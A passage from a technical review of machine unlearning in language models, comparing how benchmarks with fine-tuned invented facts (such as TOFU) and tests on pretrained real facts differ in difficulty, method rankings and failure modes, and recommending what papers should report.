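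Gemma doesn't show the same pattern. In the original Gemma model, gradient ascent lowered the ROUGE score on popular facts from 0.698 to 0.032, but on rare facts only from 0.515 to 0.267. In the fine-tuned copy, gradient difference and NPO kept scores on popular facts above 0.96 but lowered those on rare facts from 0.973 to 0.34 or less. Popularity had a large effect in every case, but whether scores fell more on popular or rare facts depended on the model, the method, and whether the model had been fine-tuned first.

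### Frequency and connections to other facts

In real data, a subject that appears often is usually also connected to many other facts. France appears in more documents than Aruba, and the model has also learned far more about France's cities, presidents, wine and football. Neither the OLMo experiment nor the two Wikipedia-based benchmarks can separate the effect of repetition from the effect of these connections.

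Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, report that both make a piece of text harder to unlearn. They estimate the difficulty of unlearning a text by making small random changes to the model's weights and measuring how much its predictions move. If $P_t(\theta)$ is the log-probability of the text's $t$-th token and $\delta$ is a random change, their measure is

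$$\mathrm{MRD} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\sum_t \frac{P_t(\theta) - P_t(\theta + \delta)}{P_t(\theta)}\,\right|.$$

A low value means that the text survives small random changes to the weights and should be hard to unlearn. However, unlearning pushes the weights in a chosen direction, so resistance to random changes is only indirect evidence of resistance to unlearning. The measure also gives each text a single number, so it can't separate the difficulty caused by repetition from the difficulty caused by connections.

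The GPT-2 experiment suggests that repeating a fact affects unlearning even when the fact has no extra connections to other facts. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) provides some evidence that connections also matter without extra repetition. The researchers fine-tuned models on passages that each contained several facts, then tried to remove some of the facts and keep the others. The models lost both groups of facts at similar rates. They had learned the facts about as well from these passages as from separate sentences, so stronger memory does not explain the result.

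These connections were much simpler than those around a celebrity, because the facts only shared a passage, but they arose entirely in fine-tuning. If sharing a passage is enough to make facts hard to separate, benchmark designers could make injected facts more like real ones by putting several in one passage, without repeating pretraining. TOFU gives each fact its own question-and-answer pair, which is probably the easiest arrangement for an unlearning method.

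Popularity also only approximates frequency. Page views measure how many people read about a subject, not how many training documents mention a fact, and UNLamb assigns the same popularity to every fact about a subject. A famous actor's birthplace may appear on thousands of pages and the name of the actor's school on very few, yet both would count as popular.

### Frequency and requests for deletion

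A private person who asks a company to delete their details is best compared with the infrequent facts. Even the less frequent books in the OLMo experiment appear near their authors' names more than 100 times, and many private people probably appear in fewer documents than that. Such a person is closer in frequency to a TOFU author than to Stephen King. This gives some support to Maini and colleagues' argument that invented authors represent the typical person requesting deletion better than celebrities do.

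The company may often have little to remove. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B could produce hardly any of UNLamb's rare facts, although their subjects all have Wikipedia pages. Hubble's models barely memorised biographies that appeared once in training. The difficult requests will mostly concern people whose details the model reproduces, perhaps because many websites copied the same text.

However, a model usually recalls an injected fact more reliably than a pretrained fact it has read equally few times. Five passes of fine-tuning raised Llama's score on UNLamb's rare facts to 0.97, close to its score on the popular ones. TOFU likewise produces nearly perfect recall of facts that the model has read only a few times, whereas facts that appear so rarely in pretraining usually leave a weak memory or none. An invented author is therefore like a celebrity in how reliably the model can answer questions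 about them, even though the model has read about them as rarely as it would about a private person.

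## Whether fine-tuning stores facts more shallowly

If injected facts are easier to remove than pretrained ones, it could be because fine-tuning stores them more shallowly. "Shallow" can mean at least four things. The fact may have few links to other facts, the model may recall it only when the wording is familiar, the fact may fade quickly when training continues, or learning it may have changed the weights only slightly.

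A fact can be shallow in one of these ways and not in another. Experiments show directly that links and wording affect unlearning, but both depend on how researchers write the training text. Fine-tuning can produce well-linked knowledge that a model uses flexibly. It is still conjecture that injected facts fade faster than pretrained ones or involve smaller weight changes, because the experiments on fading and weights have not measured both kinds of fact in the same way.

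### Few links to other facts

TOFU's invented authors have almost no links to one another. In *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for a link that a model might infer, a shared country of birth. Nine of the authors come from the United States, while some other countries have only one. The researchers removed three of the American authors and compared the results with removing authors who were the only ones from their country.

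They then made the links stronger in a version called Structured TOFU. For each American target, they picked five other American authors and invented relationships such as friend, co-author or teacher. Questions about these relationships replaced 10 of the target's 20 questions. The score combines forgetting and retention:

$$100\sqrt{R_{\text{forget}}^2 + \left(1 - R_{\text{retain}}\right)^2},$$

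where each $R$ is a ROUGE score. Zero is ideal, and a higher score means worse unlearning. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B. Direct preference optimisation is the method from which Zhang and colleagues adapted NPO.

| Method | TOFU, American | TOFU, no compatriots | Structured TOFU, American | Structured TOFU, no compatriots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 40.8 | 37.4 | 45.4 | 39.6 |
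| Gradient difference | 40.7 | 36.0 | 44.8 | 39.3 |
| KL minimisation | 73.3 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 23.5 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 27.6 |
| NPO | 45.4 | 42.3 | 45.5 | 42.1 |

The American authors were harder to remove in all ten comparisons, but never by more than six points. Adding relationships widened the gap by 2.5 points at most. The scores for authors without compatriots moved by up to 5.9 points between the two versions, even though their questions had not changed, so the effect of the new links is hard to tell from noise. The links were also one-sided, because the target's questions named the five friends and colleagues but the questions about those five did not mention the target.

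Stronger links had a much larger effect. The same researchers created PISTOL, the dataset of contracts on which Shen and colleagues later tested LUNAR. They compared removing a contract between two companies that had eight and seven contracts with removing a contract between the first company and a company that had no other contracts. With gradient difference on Llama-2-7B, the score was 65.6 for the well-connected contract and 29.4 for the other. With NPO, the scores were almost the same, at 39.8 and 37.8. Across three models and five methods, the well-connected contract was harder to remove in 14 of 15 cases.

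The models had learned all these contracts in fine-tuning, so injected facts can have links that make them harder to unlearn. TOFU's lack of links comes from the dataset rather than from fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues report that links also make facts learned in pretraining harder to remove.

### Rebuilding a real fact from its neighbours

Pretrained facts are often linked to so many other facts that a model could work out a missing one. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a Harry Potter example in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. A model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. The researchers call such a chain of facts a supporting path.

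They built a graph of the relationships in the novels and kept only the facts that the model already knew from pretraining. Their targets were the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths, which averaged about 32 paths each in Qwen3.5-27B and 28 in Gemma4-31B. A path is only as strong as its weakest fact, so they defined its confidence as

$$C(P) = \min_{t \in P} C(t),$$

where $C(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$. A path counts as broken if the model gets any fact on it wrong. Otherwise, its score is the proportion of its original confidence that it has lost.

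They compared removing only the target facts, also removing every supporting fact they could find, and removing a smaller selection. They chose the selection with a minimum cut, which finds the set of facts that breaks every known path and has the lowest total when the model's confidence in each fact is added up. The table shows the results for NPO. The first score is 1 if every path is broken. Nearby facts are those within three links of the target that don't support it, and their score is the share of answers that stayed the same.

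| Facts removed | Qwen, paths broken | Qwen, nearby facts | Gemma, paths broken | Gemma, nearby facts | Gemma, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.814 |
| Targets only | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.568 | 0.897 | 0.746 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.965 | 0.647 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.777 | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.712 |

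Removing only the targets left many paths intact, especially in Gemma. Removing all the supporting facts broke almost every path but destroyed Gemma's ability to reason. The minimum cut was a compromise, but it still required removing true facts that were not targets. TOFU does not test for this problem, since one author's birthplace can't be deduced from facts about another.

The results also depended heavily on the kind of update. When the researchers used NPO with LoRA on Qwen to remove only the targets, the score was −0.168, meaning the model became more confident in the supporting facts on average. The minimum cut raised the score to 0.337.

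This is good evidence that removing a well-connected pretrained fact can require removing others. However, the researchers chose the facts with the most supporting paths, and an obscure person's birthplace may have none. The score also measures only whether the supporting facts survive, and a model that still knows them may not combine them correctly. The study included no injected facts, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between TOFU and real knowledge comes from supporting paths.

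### Recall only under familiar wording

The clearest evidence that fine-tuning can store facts shallowly comes from changing the wording of the prompt. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* used the facts in TOFU and 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 invented people. The researchers fine-tuned a model on either a single wording of each fact, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father", or three wordings.

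When fine-tuned on one wording of each family fact, Llama-2-7B gave the missing part of the fact an average probability of 0.95 in the original sentence but only 0.47 in a new one. With three wordings, the figures were 0.92 and 0.68. On TOFU, fine-tuning on one wording gave a probability of 0.99 for the original answers and 0.12 for reworded ones. The TOFU figures exaggerate the loss of the fact, because they measure the probability of a whole sentence that the model might phrase differently.

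O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested whether models could use a new fact as well as repeat it. One of their invented facts is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. A model might repeat this and still fail to conclude that a Zorvathine container would melt if filled with liquid nitrogen. When the researchers trained Qwen3 models on one sentence per fact in two fixed formats, the share of answers that stated the relevant fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. With 24 varied examples per fact, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

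Pretraining can also produce this kind of shallowness. Hubble's models depended more on the original wording when their pretraining data contained exact copies. Fine-tuning doesn't always produce it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents about a single false claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model trained on it used the false temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

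Most of these implanted beliefs also survived direct challenges. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, and they had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The main exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Beliefs that came only from a prompt held up much less well when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found the same weakness even after training a model to accept the facts in its prompt.

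### What varied wording does to unlearning

One might expect a fact learned in several wordings to be harder to remove. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* tested this with gradient ascent and task vectors. The researchers ran each method at several strengths and plotted how quickly the model lost the target facts and the facts it should keep. The area under the curve is 0.5 if the model loses both at the same rate, and higher if it loses the target facts faster.

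With three wordings for every fact, unlearning was at least as selective as with one wording in 19 of 24 combinations of model, dataset and method. The average area rose slightly, from 0.605 to 0.635. Further experiments in the same study showed how this could happen even if better-learned facts are harder to remove. Unlearning became harder when only the target facts had three wordings and easier when only the retained facts did. When every fact had three wordings, the added protection for the retained facts slightly outweighed the added difficulty of removing the targets.

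The simple view therefore holds if the model learns only the target better, but it can fail if training also strengthens everything around the target. The experiment does not fully separate varied wording from frequency, because a fact with three wordings also had three training texts instead of one.

The study tested only fine-tuned facts. If its results carry over to pretraining, the varied wording of real documents makes a celebrity's details harder to remove but also helps the model keep related facts. Wording alone would then be a poor explanation for why pretrained facts should be harder to remove cleanly.

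How facts are grouped matters more than how many wordings they have. When the same passages contained both target and retained family facts, the area under the curve with gradient ascent was only 0.45 to 0.54. Choosing the forget set to cover whole passages increased the area in all 18 cases, by 0.02 to 0.13. Putting each fact in its own sentence within a mixed passage increased it by 0.09 to 0.14. Real biographies often put several facts in one sentence, which probably makes those facts harder to separate.

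### Fading under further training

An injected fact might also be shallow in that ordinary training soon erases it. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) added strange passages to the fine-tuning data of PaLM-8B, then continued training without them. One passage describes mammals arriving from Uranus 79 million years ago on a space toilet. They made about 200 versions of each passage and checked whether the model could still predict each passage's four to six unusual keywords.

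They also wrote mundane passages that used the same keywords in sensible ways, and jumbled passages with the words in random order. The model forgot both much sooner than the strange passages, which it remembered for tens of thousands of steps. After seeing a strange passage only ten times, it could still predict some of the keywords 10,000 steps later.

Invented authors seem closer to the mundane passages, because a novelist from Santiago who writes about true crime doesn't contradict anything the model knows. This suggests that TOFU's facts would fade fairly soon, but they might last longer than the mundane passages did. Those passages describe things like a concert or sheep on a farm, and later training text may keep changing what the model predicts in such ordinary contexts. An invented author's name will probably never appear again, so later training may do less to overwrite the facts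 about that author.

The experiment is also small. It used five strange passages, and most runs processed two examples per step, so 10,000 steps covered only 20,000 examples. By contrast, Hubble's early insertions faded over about 75 billion tokens. A fact that survives the PaLM experiment could still disappear over roughly as much training as pretrained facts have survived.

O'Neill and colleagues found that how much a fact fades depends mostly on what the model learns next. They taught Qwen3-4B 20 invented facts, one after another. When they taught every fact with repeated sentences, the model finished by answering 1 percent of questions about the earlier facts correctly, compared with 46 percent when they used varied examples. In a separate experiment, they taught one fact and then ten others, changing the training style for each part. The table shows the final accuracy on the first fact.

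| How they taught the first fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentences | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Teaching the first fact more flexibly did not make it last longer. Most of these facts contradicted common knowledge, like the strange passages in the PaLM study, yet many faded after the model was taught only a few other facts. The difference may come from the later training, which consisted of similar new facts here and general instructions in the PaLM study.

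Some of the apparent fading was also a loss of access. After learning 20 facts by repetition, the model failed every question about a given fact in 54 cases, but the sentence stating that fact typically kept 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained in training. About two-thirds of the wrong answers gave information from a later fact. However, the researchers did not show that anyone could recover the forgotten answers, and the repeated training may also have damaged the model's general ability.

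Facts from pretraining can become inaccessible in a similar way. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) pretrained small models on synthetic facts, then fine-tuned them only on new ones. Recall of the old facts collapsed, returned as fine-tuning continued, then declined more slowly. The old facts must have remained stored through the collapse, because the models weren't trained on them again. A sudden drop in recall is therefore weak evidence that a fact was stored shallowly, whether the model learned it in pretraining or fine-tuning.

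### Small changes to the weights

An injected fact changes the weights very little compared with the whole of pretraining, but so does any single pretrained fact. A useful comparison would have to isolate the weight changes that each fact requires.

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, did this for groups of fine-tuned facts. They taught four models which actors had appeared together in films, then ran each model using its fine-tuned weights for some words in a sentence and its weights from before fine-tuning for the rest. If the model could complete the fact, the fine-tuned weights at those words were enough to recall it.

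In a sentence such as "Zendaya co-starred with", the important places were the first actor's name and the last word before the answer. Using the fine-tuned weights only at those two places nearly matched the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned model, while using them everywhere else left accuracy close to zero. In the Llama and Gemma models, much of the effect at the last word came from the final layers' feedforward networks, which process each token separately.

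The results were similar for real actors in invented films, invented actors in invented films, and real actors whom the researchers falsely assigned to real films. This is one of the few comparisons that varies whether the person is real while keeping the training stage fixed. It provides no evidence that a model stores an injected fact differently because the person is invented. The researchers did not apply the method to pretrained facts, which would require a version of the model from before it learned them.

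The location of a fact can also change. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) traced the connections that GPT-2 Small used to recall newly learned facts. More than 60 percent of those connections changed during training on further facts. Mixing some of the original examples back into the training data reactivated some of the old connections and reduced forgetting.

Sun and colleagues found that the model's memory of the strange passages depended on a small part of the weight change. When they cancelled the smallest 90 percent of the updates from learning a passage, the model could still recall it. When they cancelled the largest 20 percent, the model could no longer predict any keywords. A memory can therefore depend on relatively few weight changes and still last for thousands of steps.

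This also gave them a way to prevent such memories from forming. Every 500 steps, they kept only the largest 15 percent of the total weight changes and reversed the rest. The model still learned its main task but hardly remembered the strange passages, probably because the main task caused most of the largest changes. The method has to run during training, so it can't remove a fact already stored in a finished model.

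A larger weight change doesn't guarantee deeper knowledge. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, 24 training steps on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples did, but left the model worse at using the fact.

Slocum and colleagues looked for differences in the model's activations instead. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, then trained linear probes to separate false statements from true ones, including 20 facts they had not implanted. The probes identified most of the implanted false facts as false, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events that could have happened but didn't.

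TOFU's invented authors are similarly plausible and contradict nothing in the pretraining data. But a model learns about each one from 20 question-and-answer pairs instead of thousands of varied documents, so its activations may look different. The researchers also did not try to unlearn the facts they implanted. Even if a probe can't distinguish an implanted fact from a genuine one, gradient ascent or NPO may affect the two differently.

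## Whether success on injected facts predicts success on real ones

Three things could carry over from injected facts to real ones: a method's score, the ranking of methods, and the kind of failure, such as damage to facts about similar people. If $I_m$ is the score of method $m$ on injected facts and $R_m$ is its score on real ones, the score carries over when $I_m \approx R_m$. The ranking carries over when, for any two methods $a$ and $b$,

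$$I_a > I_b \quad \text{implies} \quad R_a > R_b.$$

A company that has promised to erase someone's details needs the score to carry over, not just the ranking.

The evidence that results on injected facts carry over to real ones is strongest for the kinds of failure that occur. Scores vary so widely, even between tests on pretrained facts, that a score on injected facts is a poor predictor of the score on real ones. Unlearning methods have ranked differently on injected and real facts, but the training settings usually differed too, and settings alone can reverse a ranking.

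### A method that won on invented people and lost on real subjects

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, introduced MANU, which switches off neurons instead of training the model further. A neuron is a unit that computes one of the model's activations. MANU gives each neuron $n$ an importance $\mathcal{I}$ for the forget set and another for the retain set, based on how its activity differs between questions with and without images. It then calculates

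$$S_n = \frac{\mathcal{I}(\text{forget}, n)}{\mathcal{I}(\text{retain}, n) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and sets the weights of the top-scoring 2 percent of neurons to zero.

On MLLMU-Bench's invented people, MANU did slightly better than gradient difference. When the researchers tried to unlearn 10 percent of the people from LLaVA-1.5-7B, multiple-choice accuracy on the targets fell from 49.2 to 38.4 percent with MANU and to 41.6 percent with gradient difference. MANU also preserved more knowledge of the other invented people and of celebrities. But its lead on the targets was only 1.4 to 3.2 points across the three forget-set sizes, and on fill-in-the-blank questions gradient difference removed slightly more knowledge of the targets at two of those sizes.

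Chew and colleagues got the opposite order on GEMMU's real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. They ranked nine methods by the average score on facts to keep minus the average score on facts to forget. Each average combines six scores, for three types of question with and without a photograph. Gradient difference came first on LLaVA and second on Qwen3-VL-8B, while MANU came sixth and fifth.

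| Model and method | Targets | Facts to keep | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, before unlearning | 60.6 | 56.8 | −3.8 |
| LLaVA, gradient difference | 1.7 | 62.6 | 60.9 |
| LLaVA, MANU | 42.0 | 46.2 | 4.2 |
| Qwen, before unlearning | 73.0 | 71.5 | −1.5 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 7.6 | 61.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen, MANU | 33.8 | 55.4 | 21.6 |

Some of gradient difference's lead comes from the scoring. On LLaVA, its multiple-choice accuracy on the targets was 4.3 percent with photographs and zero without, although a model that knew nothing would get about 25 percent by guessing. The ranking rewards accuracy below that level. Gradient difference also trains on the retain set, which probably taught the model how to word its answers and raised its score on the facts to keep above the original level. MANU does no training, so it could not gain in this way. Without either advantage, the method's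 difference on LLaVA would still be about 47, far above MANU's.

A second test on real people ranked the methods in the same order. *PPU-Bench* (Guang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used facts about 500 public figures that its models had already learned, with no fine-tuning to teach them. After unlearning 30 percent of the people, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on questions with photographs of them fell from 60.4 to 14.0 percent with gradient difference, but only to 56.2 percent with MANU. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model's accuracy fell from 62.7 to 10.7 percent with gradient difference and to 60.1 percent with MANU.

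The reversal therefore seems real, but its cause is unclear. Chew and colleagues list MLLMU-Bench among the benchmarks that use the same settings for every method, whereas they tuned each method separately. Gradient difference removed little on MLLMU-Bench, but this may have been because the step size was too small. GEMMU includes invented people and landmarks, but Chew and colleagues ranked the nine methods only on real subjects. Ranking the methods on both, with the same tuning procedure, would have shown much more directly whether the source of the knowledge changes the order.

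### Settings that reverse a ranking

Chew and colleagues also showed that the ranking of two unlearning methods can reverse when the knowledge stays the same. They ran RMU and KL minimisation on LLaVA with the same real subjects and changed only the step size. RMU did much better at 0.00001, where KL minimisation had almost no effect, but KL minimisation did much better at 0.00005.

Different unlearning methods need very different step sizes. The best step size on LLaVA ranged from 0.000001 for gradient ascent to 0.0002 for refusal training, a factor of 200. On Qwen, three of the four step sizes tried for refusal training left the model's knowledge of fruits essentially unchanged after eight passes. A researcher who had tried only those three would have concluded that refusal training doesn't work.

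Tuning each method separately can still give misleading results if the search stops too early. On Qwen, Chew and colleagues tried step sizes for KL minimisation only up to 0.00002. They selected that largest value, and accuracy on photographs of the targets stayed at 88.8 percent. On LLaVA they tried step sizes up to 0.00005, and accuracy fell from 74.9 to 47.3 percent. KL minimisation ranked third on LLaVA and seventh on Qwen, and the narrower search on Qwen could explain much of that difference.

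Settings don't carry over well between injected and real facts in text models either. For gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) used a step size of 0.0002 on TOFU's invented authors but 0.000008 on RWKU's famous people, which is 25 times smaller. For gradient difference, it was 40 times smaller on RWKU. Someone who used the TOFU settings on RWKU would risk destroying the model, and might then blame the method or the facts instead of the step size.

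Methods can also change between benchmarks, because TOFU supplies a retain set and RWKU does not. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared methods on both, using models that generate text by filling in masked words. Every method trained on a retain set in the TOFU test, but none did in the RWKU test. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) omits gradient difference on RWKU because the method needs a retain set. A method that does well on TOFU because it makes good use of retained examples therefore cannot repeat that success on RWKU.

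Some improvements do carry over. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) introduces a framework that researchers can add to existing methods, and reports that it improves forgetting and retention on average on both TOFU and RWKU. For one existing method, CEU, the framework raised retention from 0.576 to 0.741 on the largest TOFU task and from 0.07 to 0.68 on the largest RWKU task. However, CEU's retention on TOFU without the framework would have been a very poor guide to its retention on RWKU.

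### Why a single score predicts little

Even on the same benchmark of pretrained facts, one method can produce very different scores. In the original RWKU experiments, NPO with full fine-tuning cut Llama 3's score on the targets by about two-thirds. In *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), the same method only cut a Llama 3.2 model's score on RWKU's first set of questions from 39.7 to 35.9. The models, settings and questions differed, but they would usually differ between a published TOFU score and a real deletion request too.

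Fine-tuning the facts into a model can also distort the score for general ability. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, followed the TOFU and MUSE procedures and found that fine-tuning substantially reduced the models' ability to follow instructions before any unlearning began. An unlearning method may therefore appear to preserve general ability because the fine-tuning had already damaged it. Fan and colleagues worked mainly with WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, because it does not require this fine-tuning.

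Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that common tests can overstate or understate how much a model has forgotten. Guo and colleagues used one such test, retraining, which other researchers often do on retained data instead. Correct answers that return after retraining are evidence of hidden facts only if the retraining taught the model nothing about the forget set.

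To check this, Feng and colleagues used Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU and so could not have learned about its invented authors. They created 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author, fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on others from the set, which they describe as being about different people. Accuracy rose significantly, even though the model had no forgotten facts to recover.

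TOFU's questions must share patterns that help a model choose the right answer. The researchers do not identify these patterns. But GPT-4 wrote all of TOFU's biographies, and the correct answers may resemble one another in ways that the wrong answers do not. If so, tests that retrain a model on TOFU can make unlearning look less successful than it was. The random birthdays in Guo and colleagues' experiments largely avoid this problem.

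Feng and colleagues found a prompt that raised a small Llama model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 39.9 to 53.8 percent, although the model had never undergone unlearning. A higher score after such a prompt is therefore weak evidence that an unlearned model still holds the facts it was meant to forget.

Results also depend on how the model has to answer. Researchers can score a multiple-choice question by checking which letter the model gives the highest probability, or by comparing the length-adjusted probabilities of the full answers. After further training on WMDP, unlearned models tended to regain their original accuracy when Feng and colleagues scored the letters, but not when they scored the text, particularly after NPO. In another test, both RMU and NPO made it slightly harder to get the model to choose the right letter. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU made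 success less likely than in the original model, while NPO made it more likely. These tests all used pretrained knowledge, so even on real knowledge, the ranking of two methods can depend on the form of the question.

### Failures that carry over

Gradient ascent fails in much the same way on injected and real facts. On TOFU's larger forget sets, it soon left models producing gibberish. *ZeroUnlearn* reports the same pattern on RWKU, where gradient ascent cut the target score from 39.7 to 1.6 but raised the model's perplexity from 12.9 to 976. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so this model could hardly predict ordinary text.

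On the invented people in MLLMU-Bench, Liu, Dou and colleagues found that gradient ascent and gradient difference worked better on questions with photographs than on questions in text alone. Guang and colleagues later found a much larger gap for real celebrities. Gradient difference cut Qwen's accuracy on photographs of the targets to 14.0 percent, but its accuracy on text questions about them rose slightly, from 60.0 to 62.3 percent, so the model could still answer questions that named people it no longer recognised.

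Guang and colleagues also tried removing only the sensitive facts about each person while keeping the rest. Gradient difference lowered accuracy on photographs from 65.3 to 34.8 percent and on text questions from 60.2 to 31.2 percent. The same faces appeared in both the forget and retain sets, so the model could no longer succeed by failing to recognise them. The design of the forget set strongly affected the kind of failure, even though the model had learned all the facts in pretraining.

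A model can pass a test on injected facts and still fail in ways the test can't detect. For example, a model that passes TOFU may still be able to work out a removed fact from others it knows.

### The case for injected facts

Tests on injected facts still have advantages. Researchers know exactly what they taught the model and can train a reference model with little compute. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, also points out that injected facts have little entanglement with real data. This makes it easier to trace a change in the model's answers to the unlearning method.

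Screening methods on injected facts before running more resource-intensive tests could reject some that do well on pretrained knowledge. Gradient difference performed poorly in the original TOFU experiments but took first and second place on GEMMU. Rejecting every method that failed on TOFU would have excluded it. The two benchmarks use different kinds of models, though, so the results do not strictly contradict each other.

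The strongest defence of testing on injected facts is that some real deletion requests also concern facts learned in fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues describe a common case in which a general model memorises sensitive information while a company adapts it to a particular task. For example, an insurer might fine-tune a public model on its customers' claims and then receive a deletion request from one customer. The insurer would have the original model and a complete list of the documents it used, as a researcher does with TOFU. An injected test matches this situation well, except that the customers are real and some may appear in the pretraining data.

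Such a company might not need approximate unlearning. Qiu and colleagues describe methods that split the fine-tuning data into parts and save checkpoints trained on different parts. After a deletion request, the company can restart from a checkpoint trained without the customer's records and repeat only the later training. Some versions train and store only small added components, which saves more compute and storage. These methods guarantee that the records had no influence on the new model, but the company has to set them up before fine-tuning.

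*SoK* warns that relying too heavily on one benchmark may lead researchers to optimise for the test instead of for real unlearning requests. A method that exploits the separation between TOFU's question-and-answer pairs could keep improving on that benchmark without getting any better at removing facts a model learned in pretraining from thousands of web pages.

### Outdated programming interfaces

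Liu, He and colleagues (2026) make a related objection to injection in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*. They accept that teaching the facts first guarantees the model has seen them and gives researchers control. But they point out that the extra training changes the model's original knowledge, so the test no longer starts from the model people use.

Their own targets come from pretraining. An application programming interface (API) lets one program use another, for example through a function that a software library provides. Libraries replace old functions with new ones, but coding models have learned from years of old code and keep suggesting the outdated versions. In PyTorch, for example, a model may use `torch.norm` where it should now use `torch.linalg.norm`.

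The researchers built the forget data in several steps:

1. They took 145 verified pairs of old and new functions from eight Python libraries and found 65,596 pieces of open-source code that used the new ones.
2. They cut each piece just before the function appeared and had the model complete it five times.
3. They kept the example only if at least one completion used the old function.
4. They put half of the examples for each pair in the forget set and saved the other half to test whether forgetting extended to new code.

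The researchers repeated the filtering for three coding models. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, this left 3,043 examples in the forget set, covering 81 of the 145 pairs. To build the retain set, they took one of the same five completions for each forget example, choosing one that contained the most common function that wasn't outdated. The model was therefore trained on something it already tended to do in that situation.

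This procedure confirms that the model has the unwanted habit without the need to instill it by fine-tuning. However, the filter can let through models that rarely show the habit. A model that uses the old function in only 5 percent of its completions has a 23 percent chance of producing it at least once in five attempts. If the researchers measured the starting rate on those same five completions, some of the later drop in that rate would have happened without unlearning.

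The table shows results for Qwen on unseen PyTorch code. The last column compares the model's completions of unrelated code before and after unlearning.

| Method | Uses old function | Uses new function | Unrelated code unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.1% | 11.1% | 100.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.0% | 1.6% | 52.5 |
| Gradient difference | 5.5% | 24.7% | 95.4 |
| KL minimisation | 3.9% | 6.8% | 68.5 |
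| NPO | 17.1% | 14.3% | 91.7 |

Gradient difference had the best overall balance, as on GEMMU, and gradient ascent again did widespread damage. Liu, He and colleagues took their settings from earlier studies instead of tuning every method for this task, so better settings could change the ranking. The retain set also suited gradient difference unusually well because it gave the model an acceptable alternative for each example in the forget set.

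Scores can also vary widely within pretrained knowledge. Before unlearning, Qwen used outdated functions in about 35 percent of completions for each of two other libraries, SciPy and TensorFlow. After gradient difference, the rate was 21.2 percent for SciPy and 2.4 percent for TensorFlow. Even with the same model and method and nearly the same initial rate, one library's result would have poorly predicted the other's, so it is unreasonable to expect a single TOFU score to predict both.

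### What a paper should report

A paper should state when the model learned the target facts and whether the subjects are real. The term "real-world knowledge" is too vague, because it could describe UNLamb's rare facts, which are about real subjects, even though the models learned most of them in fine-tuning. If the researchers injected the facts, they should also say whether the original model could already answer some of the questions.

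Papers should report accuracy before unlearning, along with the score a model could get by guessing. LLaVA answered only about half of MLLMU-Bench's multiple-choice questions correctly before unlearning, compared with 75 to 80 percent for GEMMU's targets, so a ten-point drop means something different in each case. For injected facts, papers also need to report the model's general ability before the fine-tuning that taught those facts, so that readers can see how much damage the fine-tuning did.

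For injected facts, researchers can report the exact number of examples, wordings and training passes. It is harder to measure how often a real fact appears in pretraining data that is secret, but a count from a similar public dataset would still help. Liu, He and colleagues acknowledge that functions may be harder or easier to forget depending on how often they appear in code, but they did not measure this. Without such figures, results on celebrities or popular software are weak evidence about unlearning a private person's details, because those details probably appear in far fewer documents.

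Tests of retained knowledge should include questions about facts similar to the forgotten ones, as well as general exams. For each example in the forget set, Liu, He and colleagues searched 100,000 files for the five most similar pieces of code that used neither the old nor the new function. For facts about people, an equivalent would be questions about others with the same occupation, family or employer. The test questions should differ from those used in training, since a model can memorise the retained examples and still lose related facts.

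Feng and colleagues recommend testing the same knowledge in several question formats, and limiting and disclosing how much information a test could add to the model. When a test involves further training, it is useful to give the same training to a model that never learned the target facts. If that model's score also rises, a rise in the unlearned model's score does not show that it had retained the facts.

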